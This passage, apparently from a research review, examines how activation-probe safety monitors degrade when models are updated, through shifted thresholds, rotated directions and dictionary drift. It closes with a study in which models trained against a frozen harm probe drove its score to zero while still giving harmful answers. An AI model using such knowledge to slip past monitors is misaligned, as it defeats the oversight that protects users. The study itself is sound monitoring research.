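A successful repair also doesn't show that the model still uses the information in the same way. Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment changed a model's answers while the information behind them stayed about as decodable. Similarly, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while newly fitted probes showed no clear trend.

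### How a direction can rotate without breaking the probe

Tsatsos found much less damage than Duan did. The old probes' AUC on XSTest hardly changed, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose a and c both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On average, a is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, while c is 0 for both. The probe flags a request if the first number exceeds 2.33. Different updates would then have the following effects, where "rotation" is the change in the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one:

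| Update | Rotation | AUC of the old probe | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.92 | 1% |
| Second number rises by 1 for harmful requests | 27° | 0.92 | 1% |
| First number becomes a + 2c | 0° | 0.74 | 15% |
| First number rises by 1.3 for all requests | 0° | 0.92 | 15% |

Whether a probe still works after an update depends on how the update changes its scores. A rotation towards something the probe doesn't use won't make it less accurate, and a probe can fail without any rotation.

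Tsatsos compared the measured losses with a simple prediction. The prediction assumes that safe and unsafe activations form two equally round clouds, and that the line between their centres rotates away from the probe by an angle θ without getting shorter. The probe then keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.92. In the four models trained on a stronger model's output, cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86, but the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation may therefore have been in directions the probes ignore, although the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

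The rotation also wasn't specific to harm. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts.

The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | Two chat models, 2 and 7 billion parameters | Four base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Further training | LoRA with three purposes | Training on a stronger model's output, or the developer's chat training |
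| Properties | Four | Harmful requests |
| Activations | Last token, in chat format | Average of the last eight tokens, as raw text |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Layer chosen for accuracy on the base model |
| Main result | Share of cases with a large drop | Average change in AUC |

Duan's and Tsatsos's results are closest where both studies tested the same distinction. Duan's XSTest probe, which separates the same two kinds of prompt as Tsatsos's, had large drops in only 8% of cases. Even if all of these came after fine-tuning, they would make up 12% of the fine-tuning cases. Nearly half of Duan's large drops (360 of 768) came from the probe for personal information, a property Tsatsos did not test. The choice of layers probably also contributes to the difference, because Duan counted every layer tested, while Tsatsos counted only one that had worked well.

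Duan's larger losses for harmful requests are harder to explain. In a third study, described below, LoRA training lowered the AUC of harm probes by a median of only 0.009, and the researchers could not say why this loss was so much smaller than Duan's.

We also can't tell from a stable AUC what the probe detects. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the best text-only classifier on XSTest, but on OR-Bench their lead was only 0.03 to 0.20 AUC. Some of what carried over to the successors may therefore be sensitivity to alarming wording, which a new version would probably keep.

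### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

In the last row of the two-number table, an update raises every score by the same amount. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but many more harmless requests exceed the old threshold. Tsatsos's data already showed signs of this. The probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38–68% on the models trained on a stronger model's output.

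Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied the problem directly. They trained probes for harmful requests on the older version of a model, set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, and applied both unchanged to the newer version. They did this 18 times, with 16 updates to public models. These are five of the results:

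| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

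In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts. No AUC in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.0058.

The first row is fairly close to what normally distributed scores would produce. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If all scores rise by 1.30 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. An AUC of 0.917 means that harmful prompts score 1.96 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, so the same shift should raise the true-positive rate from 36% to 82%. The measured rate rose from 40% to 79%.

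The spread of the scores generally changes too. If it grew by 20%, a shift of 1.09 would produce the same false-positive rate. Shire and Kim therefore modelled each update by rescaling the old harmless scores to the new average and standard deviation. In 63 tests on the second group of updates, at several layers each, the estimated change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the average. This method explains a change after the fact, since it uses scores from the updated model.

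The false alarms may occur on exactly the requests that need the most care. At one middle layer, the Mistral probe flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 tests in the first group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second group, which covered later versions and individual training steps, it doubled in 2 of 9 tests and fell by more than half in one. The kind of update may not be what caused this difference, because the first group used raw text and the second mostly used chat formatting. Hardware is an unlikely explanation, since running identical Mistral weights on two types of Nvidia chip changed the activations slightly at 16 of 17 layers but changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value.

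Several results suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes activations more than the training that follows it. In OLMo 2, Shire and Kim found a large change after supervised fine-tuning and hardly any after the next two steps, although the formatting also changed at the fine-tuning step. On the same family of models, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models given only reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of the base models. However, after the Mistral chat update in the last row, the probe caught only half as many harmful requests as before, which is a reason not to rely on this pattern.

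The content of further training seems to matter more than its length. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on general instructions and on a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. Neither kind of training had done more damage after 400 steps. At the layer the probe used, safety training shifted the representations of harmless prompts by 51 units. The shift was almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it was large enough to move them about 2 units along that direction. With general instructions, the movement along the probe's direction was close to zero. Each kind of training was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

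### Resetting the threshold

A deployer can detect such a change by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many exceed the threshold. Across all the layers tested in Shire and Kim's first group, this check caught 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 11% of the others. A check based on Duan's criteria for AUC caught 2% of the same doublings and halvings.

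The same prompts can be used to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the new threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. In the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The prompts have to resemble the harmless requests the probe will receive in use. Shire and Kim cite another study in which a threshold that was reset using a different kind of harmless input missed its target.

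If an update worsens how the probe ranks requests, resetting the threshold can't restore the ranking. In the two-number example, when the first number becomes a + 2c, its standard deviation grows to 2.24. A threshold of 5.2 would bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the probe would then catch only 8% of harmful requests, down from 37% before the update. Realignment would repair this case completely. After the uniform shift of 1.3, however, a new threshold is enough.

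Realignment can still leave the threshold wrong because it recovers the old activations only approximately, and a least-squares prediction usually varies less than the quantity it predicts. If realignment preserves the ranking and the average score but shrinks the spread by 20%, the AUC is unchanged, while the share of harmless requests above the old threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. An error too small to affect the AUC can change the false-positive rate several-fold because that rate depends on the few highest harmless scores.

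Shire and Kim tried realignment on their updates and fine-tuned models, fitting the maps only on harmless prompts. The AUC was acceptable in every case, both before and after realignment. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a version of the least-squares map, and in 13 of them with a map that can only rotate the activations and so can't shrink them.

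Shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation. Shire and Kim wrongly predicted how much each map would shrink the scores, and which map did better depended on how strongly they had penalised large coefficients in the probe. Whatever the cause, someone who realigns a probe should remeasure its false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

These results also limit what we can conclude from Duan's reassuring figures for quantisation, which are AUCs and so measure only ranking. A probe might rank inputs just as well on a quantised model and still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim mention a study of pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In that study, a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold.

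### Using a base model's dictionary on a chat model

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so researchers often train one on a base model and use it on later versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained one with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to post-trained versions. The inputs also changed, from documents like those in the pretraining data to chat conversations. If an entry behaves differently there, the cause could be the change of model, the change of inputs or both.

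The evidence is mixed on whether a dictionary trained on a base model still works on the chat model. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 study by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. For the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

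Entries may change meaning even when the reconstruction is still good. According to Tsatsos, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, found that reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse on chat models, but the entries were active in different patterns. The paper concludes that following how existing features change may explain more about fine-tuning than searching for entirely new ones. The old descriptions of entries have to be checked again, as with the dictionaries that Lim and colleagues adapted to new inputs.

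*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Gemma 3 model on four tasks and uses a fixed dictionary to describe what changes. The paper correctly attributes any change in the entries' activity to the model, because the dictionary stays the same. But the size of the change can be misleading. An entry that switches on above 5 becomes inactive if its input falls from 5.1 to 4.9, even though the model's activation has hardly changed. A fixed dictionary may also have no entry for something the model learned only during fine-tuning. Crosscoders are meant to help with this by learning one dictionary for both the original and fine-tuned models.

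Two training runs with the same method will also differ by chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore uses a single base-model dictionary to compare five post-training runs of Qwen3-1.7B, some of which differ only in random seed. A change that appears with one seed but not another shouldn't be attributed to the training method.

### When the probe's score becomes a training target

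So far, the developers had no intention of changing a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models specifically to lower it. For harmful behaviour, the researchers used a Llama 3 chat model whose tendency to refuse they had removed and a Mistral chat model that had never had any moderation. The model writes a completion, a probe gives each token a score z, where a positive score means "harmful", and training minimises the average of

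max(0, 1 + z)

together with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A token with z = 2 costs 3, and the cost reaches zero at z = −1. The researchers compared three ways of treating the probe. They froze it, updated it after every training step, or trained a new one from scratch each time.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Another language model rated the answers' harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless completions had moved together across the probe's boundary but remained separable. This is the same uniform shift as in the two-number example, except that training rewarded it here. Resetting the threshold on harmless completions would probably have exposed much of the problem.

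Updating the probe made this harder, because its boundary moved with the activations. By the end, its direction had turned by up to 90 degrees, and the models' answers had become much less harmful. Training a new probe at every step worked about as well. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested whether it would contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

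The less harmful answers were often not what a developer would want. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses in the selected models. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a chicken "bomb dish". Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The probe penalises harmful content but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The answers in the honesty experiment, by contrast, remained coherent.

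The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to see whether they could still decode the information. For harmfulness, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes could also still decode harmfulness after training against a frozen probe, so in that case the old probe had failed even though the information remained. The main exception was that some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers trained a new probe at every step.

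They conclude that training against probes doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. However, their main test used completions from existing datasets, not text written by the trained models. It shows that the models' activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text, which a classifier that sees only the text might also do. A developer would also want to know whether a new probe could detect harmful behaviour by the trained model that its text doesn't reveal. Unlike Dingeto's method, this training doesn't reward a model for keeping chosen facts decodable, so longer or stronger training against probes could have a different result.
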